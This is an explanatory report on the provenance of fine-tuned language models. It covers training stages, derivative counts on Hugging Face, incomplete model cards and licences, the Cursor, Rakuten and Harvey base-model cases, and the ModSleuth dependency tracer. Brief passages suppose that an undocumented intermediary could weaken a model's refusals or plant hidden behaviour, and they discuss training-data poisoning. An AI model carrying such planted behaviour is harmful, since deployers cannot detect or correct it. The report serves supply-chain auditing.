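# Provenance and Supply Chain Risk in Fine-Tuned Language Models

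## How fine-tuned models are made and supplied

The provenance of a language model is the full record of the models it descends from, the rounds of training it went through, the datasets used in each and the organisations that passed it on. The record matters because few organisations that use a language model trained it themselves. One developer trains and releases a general model, other firms adapt it, often one after another, and a bank or a hospital uses the result. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, regard this division of labour as a normal sign of a maturing industry. They also point out that the comparison with other industries is imperfect, because the contributions to a trained model mix like the ingredients of a soup, and nobody can separate out one firm's share.

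### Weights and the stages that change them

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The numbers it uses in this computation are its weights, or parameters, written collectively as θ. A downloadable model consists of a file of weights, a tokeniser that splits text into tokens, some configuration, and usually a model card, in which the developer describes the model's origin, training, uses and limits.

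Pre-training produces the first set of weights, θ. The developer starts from random numbers and adjusts them over a very large body of text to raise the probability of each actual next token. The training objective is to lower the sum of −log p(next token | text so far) over the whole corpus. A full record would list the text sources, the filters, the training code and the checkpoints saved along the way. In the usual loose sense, a model is "open" if anyone can download its weights, but developers who release weights seldom release the full record. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

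All training after pre-training starts from existing weights. Each round of this training is a fine-tuning stage, and the model it starts from is its base model. A model made by changing another model's weights is a derivative.

Continued pre-training repeats the original training procedure on a narrower body of raw text, such as medical journals or Swahili newspapers. All the weights can change. The developer could record the corpus, its size and the exact starting checkpoint. The result is still a general text predictor, so its maker can publish it as a base model. Unless the model card names the model it was built from, a reader has little reason to suspect that there was one.

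Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with the answers it should give. The loss is the same as in pre-training, except that trainers usually compute it only over the answer. When the pairs cover many kinds of request, this stage is called instruction tuning, and it turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions. The dataset is the natural provenance record for this stage, along with a note of who or what wrote the answers, since another language model often did.

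Preference training uses comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. In one common method, developers fit a separate reward model r to the labels, assuming that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They then train the language model to produce answers with a high r. Other methods skip the reward model and directly raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The provenance record would have to include the comparisons and the instructions given to whoever made them. It would also have to include any reward model, because that model shaped the weights but is not in the released file.

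In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the trainer changes the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Preference training with a reward model often works this way. The grader may be a software test, a known answer to a maths problem or another model. The model generates much of the training text during the run, and that text is lost unless someone saves it, so a useful record must include the tasks, the grader's code and version, and at least a sample of the attempts.

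An adapter is a way of storing the result of fine-tuning as a small addition to the base model's weights. The trainer freezes a weight matrix W and learns an addition to it, typically the product of two thin matrices U and V, so that the model computes with W + UV. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; with an inner dimension of 16, U and V together hold 131,072, less than 1 per cent as many. An adapter shipped by itself leaves good evidence of its origin, because the base weights remain separate and unchanged and its configuration file normally names them. If someone adds UV to W and saves the sum, the saved weights no longer show which part came from the base model and which from the adapter.

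Merging combines finished models without using training data. The simplest method is a weighted average of their parameters, θ = αθa + (1 − α)θb, with α between 0 and 1. It requires models of the same architecture and works best when both descend from the same model. A record of the merge only has to list the parent models and their proportions, but the merged model's provenance includes the histories of both parents.

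Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student derives from whatever model it started from and contains none of the teacher's weights. The teacher still belongs in the provenance record as a source of data, along with the prompts and the generated answers.

Quantisation stores each weight w at lower precision, for instance as a small integer q and a shared scale s, so that w ≈ s·q. A model with 27 billion weights takes about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and roughly 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, not counting the scales. Quantisation is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, but it changes nearly every weight, and the rounding cannot be undone exactly. Some methods use a small sample of text to decide how to round. The host could record the method, the bit-width, any sample used and a cryptographic fingerprint of the original file.

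The labels in common use are coarser than this list. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, distinguishes four kinds of derivative. *HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) counts 115,211 fine-tuned models, 98,143 quantised models, 79,254 adapters and 13,028 merges on the platform as of 30 June 2025, alongside 28,384 base models. The "fine-tuned" label covers everything from continued pre-training to reinforcement learning, and there is no separate category for distillation.

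### The chain and what reaches the deployer

Write A for a training procedure and D for its data. A model's history is then a chain:

θ1 = A1(θ0, D1), θ2 = A2(θ1, D2), and so on to θn = An(θn−1, Dn).

The quantisation stage uses little or no data, and a merge takes two or more sets of weights where the other stages take one. The deployer, the organisation that puts the finished model to use, receives the final weights and whatever labels came with them. The earlier weights, procedures and datasets stay with the firms that had them, if those firms kept them.

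For example, a hospital that wants an assistant to draft discharge letters and answer staff questions might get one from a hosting company.

| Weights | Responsible party | Operation | Label that travels onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ0 | Developer of an open base model | Pre-training on D0 | Model card without a data list |
| θ1 = A1(θ0, D1) | Firm 1 | Instruction tuning | Card naming θ0 and D1 |
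| θ2 = A2(θ1, D2) | Firm 2 | Unrecorded | None; firm 1's card stays attached |
| θ3 = A3(θ2, D3) | Firm 3 | Supervised fine-tuning on medical text | Card describing D3 and naming firm 1's model as the base |
| θ4 = A4(θ3) | Hosting company | Quantisation to 4 bits | Firm 3's card plus the bit-width |

In this example, firm 3 downloaded a copy that carried firm 1's name and model card, and it honestly repeated what it found. Firm 2 may have improved the model's Dutch, weakened its refusals or planted something in it, but the hospital has no document that records firm 2's work.

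The weights alone do not settle the matter either. The total change up to firm 3 is a sum:

θ3 − θ0 = (θ1 − θ0) + (θ2 − θ1) + (θ3 − θ2).

Anyone with θ3 and θ0 can compute the left-hand side, but infinitely many splits into three parts give the same total. A copy of θ1 from firm 1 would help by isolating the combined change from firms 2 and 3, but the hospital would still have to work from the rounded θ4. Hopkins and colleagues describe the general problem using a directed graph, with models and datasets as nodes and operations as arrows. Different sets of operations can produce a final component with the same behaviour, so the component does not determine its history.

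They also describe each party by how many steps upstream it can see, and define hidden interactions as those between ancestors further upstream than that. Firm 3 can see one step upstream, and what it believes about that step is wrong. If D2 happened to contain the medical exam questions that firm 3 later uses to test θ3, the score would overstate the model's ability, and firm 3 would have no reason to doubt it.

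### Descent, training history and supplier

People who ask where a model comes from may want to know which model it was derived from, what training stages and data were used to make it, or who supplied it. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Descent, or lineage, is the narrowest of them. Even a perfect test showing that the hospital's θ4 descends from θ0 would give the same result with or without firm 2's stage. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, the American legal AI firm Harvey built its model Harvey Tenet on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A law firm that knows this can trace the lineage back one step, but still knows nothing about the documents that Harvey or Moonshot trained on.

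A complete account of a model's training data can also leave its descent unknown. Even if Firm 3 handed over every page of D3, the hospital could not tell from those pages which weights the training began with. The reverse problem, a known descent with an incomplete account of the data, may explain why two sources disagree about Inkling, a 952-billion-parameter model from the American company Thinking Machines. Global Times cites it as an example of American releases that build on Chinese models or "leverage artifacts from Chinese labs". 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of the same Hugging Face report, lists Inkling among the original American models. Both descriptions can be right if "original" refers only to lineage, and Thinking Machines trained the weights from scratch but used something Chinese, such as generated text, in the process.

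The supplier is whoever passes the model on, whether a developer, a fine-tuner, a model hub or a hosting company. The hospital knows who its host is, but the host only rounded the model's numbers. This arrangement is common. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face as ranking Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised and ready-to-tune builds of other people's models, as the third-largest source of derivatives. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, has 28,531 conversions into GGUF, a file format for running models on local machines, and that the Qwen team published 54 of them. That count is second-hand, from a summary of the same Hugging Face report, but 华尔街见闻 also reports that few of the ten largest model families offer official GGUF versions. Someone who downloads Qwen in this format is most likely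 getting a file made by someone other than the Qwen team.

### The scale of reuse

Nearly all public figures on reuse come from Hugging Face, which *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) calls the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models. That study analysed 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads up to August 2025. *The ATOM Report* (2026) also takes its primary data from Hugging Face, so agreement between such studies is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent.

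In its report of 14 August 2026, Hugging Face counted 2.96 million public model repositories, up from 2.43 million seven months earlier, according to 华尔街见闻. The next edition, Reynolds (2026), *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, appeared on 30 November. Its total was over 3 million, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

Qwen has more derivatives than any other model family. The August report, as excerpted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 of them, 2.6 times the figure for all of Meta's models. It counts 82,506 for Google's models. From January to July, 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day. The total had passed 170,000 by the November report, according to 凤凰网, which is roughly consistent with that rate.

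Alibaba put the number far higher, at more than 300,000, in a statement reported by Fortune (2026). Differing definitions may explain part of the gap. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* distinguished over 113,000 models that use Qwen as a base from over 200,000 repositories that merely tag it. The smaller figures are the better guide to lineage, though they too depend on what uploaders declare. Rahman and colleagues found that only 50,156 of 1.8 million models, or 2.79 per cent, came with a model tree, Hugging Face's display of a model's ancestry. They had to reconstruct many of the other links from listing pages and phrases such as "fine-tuned from Llama-2" in the model cards.

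Base models increasingly come from China. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI found that 63 per cent of the new fine-tuned models uploaded in September 2025 had Chinese base models, as reported in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. The gap in downloads was much smaller, with Chinese developers accounting for 17.1 per cent and American developers for 15.8 per cent in the year to August 2025. Hugging Face (2026) attributes about half of all downloads to individuals and scattered groups with no clear country, many of whom publish derivatives of models that do have a clear country of origin.

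Most American open releases above 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantised, converted or hardware-adapted versions of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻, though Global Times says only "some" were. Even if "most" is right, the claim is about the number of repositories. The chip maker AMD alone uploaded many converted versions of very large models, and converting a model's format shows much less dependence on it than spending a year training it further.

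Counts of derivatives are also a poor measure of use. In the August figures, 85.6 per cent of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5 per cent of repositories accounted for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. The statistics leave out models that firms tune and run privately, and the hospital's assistant could easily be one of those. The population of suppliers is changing as well. 凤凰网 reports that about one in seven of the repositories created in September 2026 came from software clients that identify themselves as AI agents.

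## What suppliers disclose and what they leave out

A hospital checking the origins of its discharge-letter assistant would start with what its suppliers had published, usually a model card with some structured metadata, a configuration file, a licence and sometimes a technical report. Suppliers write all of these themselves, and generally nobody verifies them before publication.

### Where suppliers declare provenance

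On Hugging Face, the model card is a text file that the uploader writes and can change at any time. Most of it is free text, but a short block at the top has structured fields for the licence, training datasets and base model. Hugging Face builds its model tree from the base-model entries, so the tree goes back only as far as each uploader in the chain has filled in the field. For example, the Japanese internet company Rakuten entered "Rakuten/RakutenAI-7B" as the base model for RakutenAI-2.0-8x7B. According to Rakuten's website, RakutenAI-7B itself started from Mistral-7B-v0.1, a model by the French company Mistral AI, but the entry on the 2.0 card does not include that earlier step.

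The base-model field is optional and unverified, according to *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a tool for testing ancestry, so an uploader can leave it blank or enter the wrong model. Hugging Face once organised a sprint in which volunteers proposed missing entries by hand, but volunteers can add an ancestor only if they can identify it some other way.

Software uses the configuration file to load the weights. The file lists the type of architecture, the number of layers and their width. Training software normally generates it from the base model's configuration, so it can contain traces of the base model that the uploader never meant to publish, although the uploader can edit the file.

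Technical reports mostly accompany large releases. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, Moonshot published a 47-page report with the weights of Kimi K3, covering the training techniques, the obstacles the company met and the infrastructure needed to run the model. Such a report can contain far more than a model card, but the developer chooses what to include, and no outside reviewer has to approve it.

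The licence appears as a tag in the metadata and, ideally, as a separate file with the full terms and the copyright notice. It sets the conditions for reuse, which often include passing on the notice. The uploader of a derivative model chooses its licence tag, which may conflict with the base model's terms.

### How much of the record is missing

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), a licence audit of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models, found that only 29.6 per cent had a base-model tag and 7.1 per cent had a tag for training datasets. *TensorDex* (2026), a paper about storing model files efficiently, examined all 2,751,212 repositories on the platform in March 2026 and found model-family information on 25.8 per cent of them. Popular models were better documented, but 54.3 per cent of the most-downloaded fifth still lacked this information. Among models below the 40th percentile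 of downloads, the share lacking it was consistently above 88 per cent.

Models trained from scratch have no parent to declare, and the platform hosts many of them, including small ones that have nothing to do with language. These figures therefore do not show that three quarters of uploaders are concealing a parent model. To measure how many models have an undeclared parent, researchers would have to know the ancestry of models that declare none. Studies also use different definitions. Horwitz and colleagues, whose count *modelDNA* cites, found no documented parentage for more than 60 per cent of models. Rahman and colleagues found a model tree for a far lower share of models than the share with filled-in tags, probably because their count was narrower.

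*Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) excludes models with no parent by using 2,055 derivatives with a recorded base model, 94 per cent of them fine-tunes. The benchmark's creators had removed the structured fields from the model cards and left the free text. The audit extracted the model names from each card and ranked them by order of appearance. The correct base model appeared in the list for 54.3 per cent of derivatives and came first for 54.2 per cent, so uploaders who name the base in their prose almost always name it first. For the remaining 45.7 per cent, this method did not find the base. The result is probably worse for models in general, because the benchmark could only include derivatives whose base somebody had recorded.

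A completed field can also be wrong. *TensorDex* reports that users frequently copy metadata from other repositories or edit it in ways that misstate a model's lineage. Firm 3's card in the hospital example had this fault. This was worse for the hospital than a blank field, which it would have asked about.

Model cards are often short or absent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67.04 per cent of models on Hugging Face had a card, with a median length of 238 words across 1,247,149 cards. That is enough for a description and some instructions, but hardly for an account of several training stages. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards for models of various types and sizes and sorted their contents into eleven recurring topics. More than 90 per cent of the cards covered architecture, evaluation metrics and compute requirements, about 60 per cent covered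 uses the model was not meant for, and about 20 per cent covered interpretability. The eleven topics include training data but not the base model, so a developer could cover all of them without mentioning where the weights came from.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, rates 13 of the large developers at the start of these chains on 100 indicators of what they make public about their main models. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) lists data sources, computing resources and downstream impact among the areas with low scores. Data sources are what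 a fine-tuner would most need to know about its base model.

Some of the drop comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several others stricter and scored four companies for the first time (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney). Leaving out xAI and Midjourney would raise the average only to about 45, so those two do not account for most of the drop. The published averages do not show how much of the rest is due to stricter criteria and how much to companies disclosing less.

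Transparency scores also depend on who compiled the evidence. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the index team prepared reports for the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). A high score means a company has made a lot of information public, not that outsiders have inspected its training records.

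Some developers that publish their models' weights still scored low on the index, including DeepSeek and Meta, according to Exame. Anyone who fine-tunes their models inherits gaps in the record that later care cannot fill. The index does not cover the many smaller firms that do the fine-tuning, so for them the metadata counts are the closest substitute for a score.

### Licences along the chain

Suppliers often leave out licence files, even though reusing a model without permission is a legal risk. *Permissive-Washing* examines a supply chain of 38,518 datasets, models and applications, in which 93.4 per cent of the 6,664 models and 96.5 per cent of the 3,338 datasets had no licence file. Many of these have a licence tag instead. But a tag that reads "MIT" does not include the copyright notice that the MIT licence requires people to keep, so even a conscientious fine-tuner may find no notice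 to pass on.

The gap is also large among language models specifically. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) counts 188,976 models without licence information and 128,157 with it, so about 60 per cent had none. This makes it hard to study how licences change between a model and its derivatives, because a comparison needs a declared licence for each. Only 64,669 parent–child pairs had both. The researchers trained a classifier to predict the missing licences, which brought the total to 141,669 pairs. More than half of these pairs therefore depend on at least one prediction. Such predictions may help to map the ecosystem, but only the rights holder can give permission to use a model.

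Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured what happens to licence terms at the last step, when software developers build a model into an application. Their audit covered 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 projects on GitHub, a platform for sharing code. In 35.5 per cent of the steps from model to application, developers dropped restrictive clauses by releasing the result under permissive terms. Terms attached to a model therefore frequently fail to reach the people who use the finished product, though the figure does not show how often fine-tuners drop them, because an application is not a derivative model. Jewitt and colleagues also built a prototype rule engine that could resolve 86.4 per cent of the licence conflicts in applications, which suggests that most of these conflicts are fixable once someone notices them.

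Licence terms can make a base model more visible. The custom licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to language models and have annual revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. The Indian Express also reports a branding requirement for commercial users with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The branding rule would not help the hospital if all the firms in its supply chain were small enough to fall below both thresholds.

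### Cursor, Rakuten and Harvey

Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, launched the coding model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. Its launch materials presented it as a new Cursor model and did not mention a base model from another company. Users then spotted references to Moonshot's Kimi and pressed Cursor for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Kimi employees who had examined the model.

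Within two days of launching Composer 2, Cursor confirmed that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to name the base for the next model. Through its Kimi account, Moonshot backed Cursor's explanation and described the use as part of an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, which trains and hosts models for others. The dispute was therefore about what Cursor had told its customers, not whether it had permission to use Kimi.

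According to eWeek, Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. The Decoder describes the same figure as a quarter of the pre-training. If it refers to total compute, Cursor used about three times as much on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on the base. That affects how much credit Cursor deserves, but a customer worried about what Moonshot trained on cannot discount that worry by three quarters, because Cursor's training started from a complete set of Moonshot's Kimi weights.

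Rakuten said that it had built Rakuten AI 3.0 on other people's work, but not whose. When it unveiled the model in December 2025, it credited "the best models from the open source community" (Rakuten, 2025). On 17 March 2026 it released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence and called the model Japan's largest high-performance AI model, again crediting the open-source community without naming a base model (Rakuten, 2026). A Japanese government programme had paid part of the training cost. The text of the model card gives a total of 671 billion parameters and repeats the general credit (Rakuten, 2026).

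Some Japanese users became suspicious of Rakuten AI 3.0 when it gave answers they did not expect from a Japanese model about disputed islands and Japan's conduct in the Second World War. They then checked its configuration file and found that it listed DeepSeek V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to 世界新聞網's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼*, a Chinese-language report that draws on the Chinese news site Guancha. King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026) reports that the file gave the model type as "deepseek_v3" and that the model's 61 layers and layer width of 7,168 also matched DeepSeek V3.

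These entries identify only the model's architecture, and a company could use DeepSeek's architecture but train new weights from random numbers. However, Rakuten had already said that it built on existing models, and after the discovery it added a file with DeepSeek's copyright notice. Together, these facts make descent from DeepSeek V3 very likely. King of Computer Media makes the stronger claim that the model is a repackaged DeepSeek V3. The configuration file cannot support that claim because it doesn't show how much training Rakuten added.

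The two outlets also differ on the licence. 世界新聞網 reports the view that Rakuten broke no law, because DeepSeek's MIT licence permits commercial use and modification. But the licence requires reusers to keep the original copyright notice, and Rakuten added the notice only after users complained. Neither outlet had found a public response from the company.

Rakuten's assurances about its data could not have revealed the problem. In October 2025, Saito and Hirate (2025), in *楽天グループにおけるAI Safety対策について*, told a Japanese government panel on AI security that Rakuten's development process gave attackers no opening to poison its training data, and that the company had no major concern about this. That may be true of Rakuten's own training stages, but Rakuten cannot give the same assurance about data that another company used before Rakuten obtained the weights.

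Harvey announced its legal model, Harvey Tenet, on 20 August 2026, according to 凤凰网's *又一家！美国法律AI公司放弃美国模型，转用Kimi K3* (2026). Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* names Kimi K3 as the base in the second paragraph of its introduction to the model and describes the training in some detail. Harvey used reinforcement learning on about 1,750 legal task environments and trained an adapter across the whole network, on roughly 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months. Fireworks AI, which worked on the training, also names Kimi K3 as the base.

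Harvey also disclosed that another Moonshot model, Kimi 2.6, graded Tenet's attempts during training. A base-model field would record the Moonshot model that Tenet started from but not the one that graded it. The company also reports that it trained separate tools for its product on GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-27B, so a law firm could be relying on systems built on three different Chinese models.

Harvey describes its training corpus as a mixture of synthetic, publicly available and expert-written material, and says that it used no customer data, but it does not list the documents. It also cannot vouch for what happened before it obtained Kimi K3. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic and American officials accuse Moonshot of training that model on the outputs of American models, and Harvey's disclosures do not help settle the accusation.

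Customers learned about the bases of Composer 2 and Rakuten AI 3.0 only because the suppliers left clues. Such clues are easy to remove, since changing a name in a configuration file or a hosted service requires no retraining. The number and width of the layers are harder to disguise because they describe the shape of the weights, but unrelated models can share them. Customers of a hosted product may never receive a configuration file. The known cases therefore come from suppliers who were careless with the evidence, and they cannot be used to estimate how many other models have a base that nobody has noticed.

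### Why suppliers keep quiet

An obvious motive for withholding details is competition, since a company may not want rivals to copy a good combination of base model, data and training method. This is a reasonable argument for keeping a dataset private, but a weaker one for withholding the name of the base model. Harvey competes with other legal AI firms and still disclosed its base model, its training algorithm, the size of its adapter and the model it used as a judge. It withheld the expert-written material, which is probably the hardest part to copy.

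Naming the base can also hurt a company's reputation. The Decoder suggests that Cursor kept quiet to avoid admitting that, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it could not build its own frontier model. This is the outlet's guess, and Sanger said only that the company had made a mistake. The base's national origin may have mattered more to Rakuten, which was promoting a publicly subsidised Japanese model when major Japanese companies had banned their employees from using DeepSeek. According to King of Computer Media, Japanese users pointed out that Rakuten had openly credited Mistral for its earlier model.

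The usual argument for disclosure is that getting caught is more embarrassing than telling the truth, and the cases of Cursor and Harvey support it. The Decoder also argues that Cursor could have advertised its use of an open model as a cheap way to get strong results. Harvey did roughly that. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* notes that the company used Chinese weights for privileged client work and announced this itself. But a supplier will also consider the chance that nobody finds out, and the cases in which silence worked are missing from the evidence because they never became public.

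Legal exposure gives suppliers another reason to say little. A list of training data can help a copyright holder bring a claim, and naming a base model invites questions about its licence. This is unlikely to explain Cursor's silence about Kimi, since Moonshot confirmed that Cursor's use was authorised. A base model's licence terms still apply when a supplier doesn't name the model, and under a licence like DeepSeek's the omission can itself break them. Silence also moves some of the risk to the deployer, who may be using a model under terms it has never seen. Whether suppliers have a separate legal duty to disclose depends on the jurisdiction.

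Documentation also takes time. According to *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), earlier audits and practitioner interviews found model documentation incomplete, unstandardised and difficult to maintain. The missing data in turn makes formal bills of materials hard to produce. The effort required is a serious objection to demanding a full history of every dataset, particularly from volunteers. It hardly applies to the base-model field, which takes one line to fill in, because a supplier that has just fine-tuned a model knows which file it started from.

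Suppliers further down the chain may not know where a model came from. Requiring firm 3 in the hospital's chain to disclose everything would have produced the same wrong answer, because firm 3 had never heard of firm 2. But firm 3 could have recorded where and when it downloaded its starting weights, along with a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. Anyone with firm 1's original file could then have seen that the two files did not match.

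## Models that shape other models through training data

The hospital could not have used a fingerprint of firm 3's starting file to find out where firm 3 got its medical text. If firm 3 had asked a commercial model to write ten thousand practice discharge letters, that model's phrasing, mistakes about drug doses and blind spots would have gone into D3. Firm 3 would then have trained the hospital's assistant to imitate them, even though the two models share no weights.

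### Influence without shared weights

In this example, firm 3 is distilling the commercial model. Developers also use models to rewrite existing text, in which case the facts come from the original and the wording from the model. A model can also filter training data by scoring each document, and the developer keeps only those that score at or above a cutoff. The filter adds no text, but the new model never learns from the documents it removes.

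A model can also label the training data for a filter or a reward model, or act as the judge that scores attempts in reinforcement learning. If the judge gives high scores to long answers, the student learns to write long answers without seeing any text by the judge.

*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) found all of these uses in the public documents of open models. The table gives examples from Olmo 3 by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Nemotron 3 Super by Nvidia, and SmolLM2 and SmolLM3 by Hugging Face.

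| Use | Example | What remains in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and two other models wrote maths problems and solutions for Nemotron 3 Super | The models' own text |
| Rewriting | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct reworked code for Olmo 3 | Existing code in a new form |
| Filtering | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct filtered generated instructions for SmolLM2 | Only the selection |
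| Labelling | Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated the examples that trained a filter for SmolLM3's maths data | Only the filter's selection |
| Scoring | Qwen3-32B judged some of Olmo 3's attempts during reinforcement learning | Nothing, unless the developer saves the scores |

A reader of a finished dataset might recognise generated text by its style. Models used to filter or judge the data add no text of their own, so the developer's documentation is usually the only evidence that they were involved.

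### ModSleuth's search through public documents

In June 2026, Adhikesaven and colleagues released ModSleuth, a system that uses Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to reconstruct these connections, which they call dependencies. A direct dependency affects the model's weights or training data. Data used to train a filter also counts as direct. An indirect dependency, such as an evaluation used to choose between versions, influences the developer's decisions without entering training. Ordinary citations and baseline comparisons are not dependencies.

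ModSleuth starts by collecting a release's technical reports, model and dataset cards, code and blog posts. It uses only official sources and sorts them into batches by topic.

ModSleuth then extracts every model and dataset name, along with the passage that mentions it, and identifies which names refer to the same thing. A paper might mention "Olmo 3 32B" where the code names a particular checkpoint. ModSleuth arranges such names in a hierarchy from general to specific and attaches each claim to the most specific name that the evidence supports. Dataset names can be harder to match. For example, the connection between "infiwebmath-3plus" and the dataset FineMath appears only in metadata spread across several repositories.

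After resolving the names, ModSleuth rereads the documents and builds the links. Each link lists an upstream item, a downstream item, the upstream item's role and the supporting passage. ModSleuth rejects links without evidence and flags contradictions between sources for an audit. Cases the audit can't resolve go to a person. ModSleuth then repeats the process on the models and datasets it has found to trace links further upstream.

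Adhikesaven and colleagues applied ModSleuth to Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, SmolLM3 and DR Tulu, an Ai2 model for research questions. They traced links upstream from these four releases and found 1,654 that passed verification. Of these, 813 connect an item to a dataset used to train it, 350 are operations on training data, such as generation or filtering, 28 are weight lineage links, and the other 463 are indirect. The longest chains had eight links.

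A base-model field can record only lineage links, of which there were 28. Data-operation links were twelve times as numerous, but these counts do not measure importance. One lineage link passes on a complete trained model, while a filtering link may concern a small part of one dataset. For each of the four releases, between 75 and 82 per cent of the links led to a model or dataset from another organisation.

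The paper's abstract gives a lower total of 1,060 because it excludes links that ModSleuth found only while investigating other releases. Adhikesaven and colleagues use the same narrower scope to compare ModSleuth with general-purpose systems working from a single prompt. The best of these, GPT-5.5 Pro, found 314 links. Most of ModSleuth's advantage came from Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, which have long data pipelines. On DR Tulu, ModSleuth found 44 links and GPT-5.5 Pro found 46.

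### Claude behind DR Tulu, Llama behind SmolLM3

DR Tulu's main paper attributes its training data to OpenAI models, but the appendix also mentions supervised fine-tuning on data from ScholarQA, an Ai2 system that answers questions from the scientific literature. ScholarQA's code calls Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default, so that model likely generated some of DR Tulu's training data. If so, someone who read only the main paper would wrongly conclude that OpenAI models produced all the generated data. The default can be changed, so only a log of the actual run could confirm which model was used.

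The chain behind SmolLM3 is one step longer. Its model card lists FineMath as a source of pre-training data. According to FineMath's card, a classifier selected the dataset's mathematical web pages, and according to the classifier's card, it was trained on ratings of educational value by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Llama's ratings therefore influenced which mathematics SmolLM3 learned from, though SmolLM3's card does not name Llama as a source.

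The Llama 3 licence forbids using the model, or "any output or results" of it, to improve other large language models. Adhikesaven and colleagues say it is open to interpretation whether this covers ratings used to train a classifier that then selected web pages. Ai2 avoided the question for some of Olmo 3's data. It rebuilt one maths dataset with Qwen3 instead of Llama, and it used only the reasoning examples in an Nvidia dataset that came from DeepSeek and Qwen models. Ai2 could do this only because it knew which models had produced the data.

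Tracing data can also reveal that benchmark data was used in training. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super on data derived from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and then reported the model's score on SWE-bench Verified as a headline result. For another model, Nemotron-Cascade, Nvidia removed training examples from any code repository that appears in the benchmark. Overlap between a model's training data and a benchmark is a reason to doubt the model's score, but it does not show how much the training raised that score.

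Adhikesaven and colleagues spoke to some of the developers afterwards and concluded that at most a few experts had already known their main findings. Some of the findings were new even to the people who had made the models.

### Undeclared dependencies and distillation

ModSleuth can find only the dependencies that developers have declared somewhere, so its totals are lower bounds. A company that publishes nothing about its data will appear to have no dependencies, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. The four releases are unusually well documented, so ModSleuth would probably find much less about a typical model.

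Nobody has a complete list of any model's dependencies to check the results against. Adhikesaven and colleagues spent many hours tracing a single model by hand and did not finish. They had Claude Opus 4.7 verify the 1,654 links by reading the cited evidence and searching the web. They acknowledge that a misreading common to Claude models could have survived both extraction and verification, since Claude Code had extracted the links.

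Distillation is easy to leave out of the record because it requires only query access to the teacher, and tests that compare weights treat teacher and student as independent. Outsiders have to look for signs of it in the student's answers. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* cites a study by Sunbowen Lee and colleagues that ranked models by how strongly they appeared to have been distilled, with GLM-4-Plus, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max at or near the top. Jamestown also cites US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones.

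A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer deliberately adds to a model's text, and it can carry over to a student model trained on that text. It would be better evidence than a general resemblance, but outsiders would need the test results to check Bessent's claim. Even a confirmed watermark would not prove deliberate distillation, because a growing share of the web text companies collect comes from other companies' models.

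### Traits that pass through unrelated data

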